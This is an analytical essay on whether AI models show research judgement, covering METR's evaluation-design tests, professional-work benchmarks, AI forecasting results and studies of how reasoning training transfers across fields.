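METR's November update covered conceptual arguments and a second task with no automatic check, which was to design new AI evaluations. Models proposed the evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America, citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the researchers didn't consider any of the proposals useful. But the scores have risen, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR wants to run.

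This test is demanding because a good evaluation has to be difficult for future models, easy to score and hard to cheat on. It is also in METR's own specialty, so the judges know which evaluations they already have and which they tried and abandoned. A model may know much less about this, which could explain some of the gap, as it would for a capable new employee.

Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments that others had written, but the standard for this task itself came from people. Suppose, for illustration, that any two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.6 because each rating combines the quality of the argument with some personal taste. Under the usual statistical assumptions, even a perfect judge of quality would then correlate with a single expert at only √0.6 ≈ 0.77. When a model falls short of human performance on such a test, the score alone doesn't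 show whether the model is a poor judge of arguments or weighs their merits differently from the people who rated them.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Better execution doesn't make up for such mistakes, since a week spent improving the wrong measure is wasted. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects that last several weeks.

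Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. An automatic test can score a thousand attempts overnight, but a researcher has to read and think about each proposed evaluation.

### Professional work

Expert ratings of a model's professional work depend a great deal on how the model is given the task. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), professionals in 44 occupations turned real pieces of their work into tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals then compared a model's result with a human's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. These models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

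Those tasks come with a full brief and the necessary files. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, came closer to ordinary employment by giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and comparing the results with the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met it, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of overall capability.

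AI companies see a similar gap on their own internal work. In November OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the gap. Naam extrapolated METR's results to get an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September. Naam puts this at 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon on Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the difference arises because the 26.7 hours is for the best models from any company, while the shorter horizons are for each company's own models. When Naam corrected for this, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

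Even these ratios are uncertain, because the METR figures are estimates based on the models' scores on other benchmarks. Naam discusses another objection, that some workplace tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete as described, but an employee may give a model a request based on a mistake.

A small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, the earlier invented model with a two-hour 50% horizon would have to succeed on 0.80 / 0.85 = 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. That means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which would shorten its 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 7.5 without any change in the model. This effect could explain part of a thirty-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

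A person who can quickly reject bad results can save a lot of time even with a model whose horizon on real work is only 12 minutes. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, from earlier in November, that suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. People there can supply the judgement and leave much of the execution to models.

### Forecasting as judgement with a delayed check

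Forecasting also needs judgement, since no program can confirm today whether a government will fall by March, although the answer will be known by then. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs contests between people and AI systems on such questions. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in its main contest, the Metaculus Cup, which no AI system had won before, as AFP reported in "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026).

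A separate comparison matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

Metaculus scores the bots against the professionals on each question as 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the bots gave to what happened and q is the probability the professionals gave it. A 20-point lead for the professionals means they typically gave the true outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A 0.26-point lead corresponds to a probability about 0.3% higher, such as 50.13% instead of 50%.

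In about a year, bots went from clearly worse than professionals to level with them at a form of judgement that people had regarded as a test of wisdom about the world. They had an advantage that a model designing evaluations lacks, because developers can use thousands of past questions with known answers to find out which methods work and to train a model to estimate probabilities. The result also reflects the whole system, including software that searches for news and combines several forecasts, rather than the model alone.

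### Does training on mathematics and code carry over?

Reinforcement learning has produced its largest gains in mathematics and programming. Whether these gains spread to other fields depends partly on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields.

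The developers had used different data and methods, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Imitation changed the network's internal activity much more, which suggests that it overwrote skills that reinforcement learning left in place.

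*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found limits to this spread. Cheng and colleagues trained models on 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved meaningfully only when the model was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues connect this difference with how often each kind of problem appears in the text models are first trained on. This is consistent with the evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, since that can help only where the model has those skills.

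Both experiments used models that are small by current standards, and nearly all their tests have a right answer. If a model reasons better about chemistry after training on algebra, some of what it learned has transferred, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish an important experiment from a trivial one.

### Two explanations of the gap

One explanation is that judgement is mostly a fast skill, and models have lacked the feedback to learn it. Kahneman and Klein argued that sound intuition requires regular cues and enough practice with good feedback. A model in training gets little of either for choosing research projects. A project's outcome may take years to emerge, and the written record consists mainly of projects that someone thought worth publishing, so the model sees few of the ideas that researchers rejected.

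The other explanation is that models do reason well, but only in the kinds of work they have practised. They have learned when to check an equation or rerun a test, but these habits don't help them decide whether an argument proves too much or whether a plan addresses the real problem. On this view, judgement involves a good deal of slow thinking, which a model needs to practise in each field.

Both explanations allow a model to prove theorems and still choose a bad metric. They differ in what they predict for other tests.

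| Test | If models lack feedback | If reasoning doesn't transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Long arguments in a field with no automatic check, such as tracing contradictions in a contract | Models do well, because the steps can be worked out | Models do badly until they practise in that field |
| Judgements with many recorded outcomes, such as forecasts | Models approach experts | Models lag unless they also practise reasoning about them |
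| Fast answers after training on thousands of graded judgements | Large improvement | Small improvement, with most of the gain when the model thinks at length |
| Choice of research projects after more training on mathematics alone | Little change | Little change |

The forecasting results support the missing-feedback explanation, since models caught up with experts where outcomes are on record. The AAAI trial of peer review also supports it, because AI reviewers were relatively good at finding technical errors and relatively bad at keeping minor issues in proportion. Finding errors in a paper on an unfamiliar subject is very different from practising on contest problems, so some reasoning does seem to transfer. But Cheng and colleagues' results on logic puzzles count against the missing-feedback explanation, because training in other fields helped little with the puzzles even though they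 have clear answers.

The missing-feedback explanation also doesn't easily account for the people in these comparisons. METR's researchers get slow and sparse feedback on their evaluations too, and philosophers get hardly any on their arguments. If feedback were all that mattered, they shouldn't be much better than the models. They may have an advantage because they set the standard, or because a few cases they know thoroughly are more useful than thousands of finished papers. Or people may be able to build good intuitions by thinking hard about a problem for months with little outside correction, as Steven Byrnes claimed about his work on lidar.

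A fairly inexpensive experiment could help decide between the explanations. Researchers could take several hundred evaluation designs that METR has already scored and train one copy of a model to predict the scores immediately, and another to reason about each design before predicting. Both copies would then judge new designs from a different organisation. If the fast copy did about as well as the slow one, that would suggest that models had lacked only the training data for this kind of judgement. If only the slow copy improved, and it kept its advantage on the new designs, that would suggest that this kind of judgement depends largely on deliberate reasoning.
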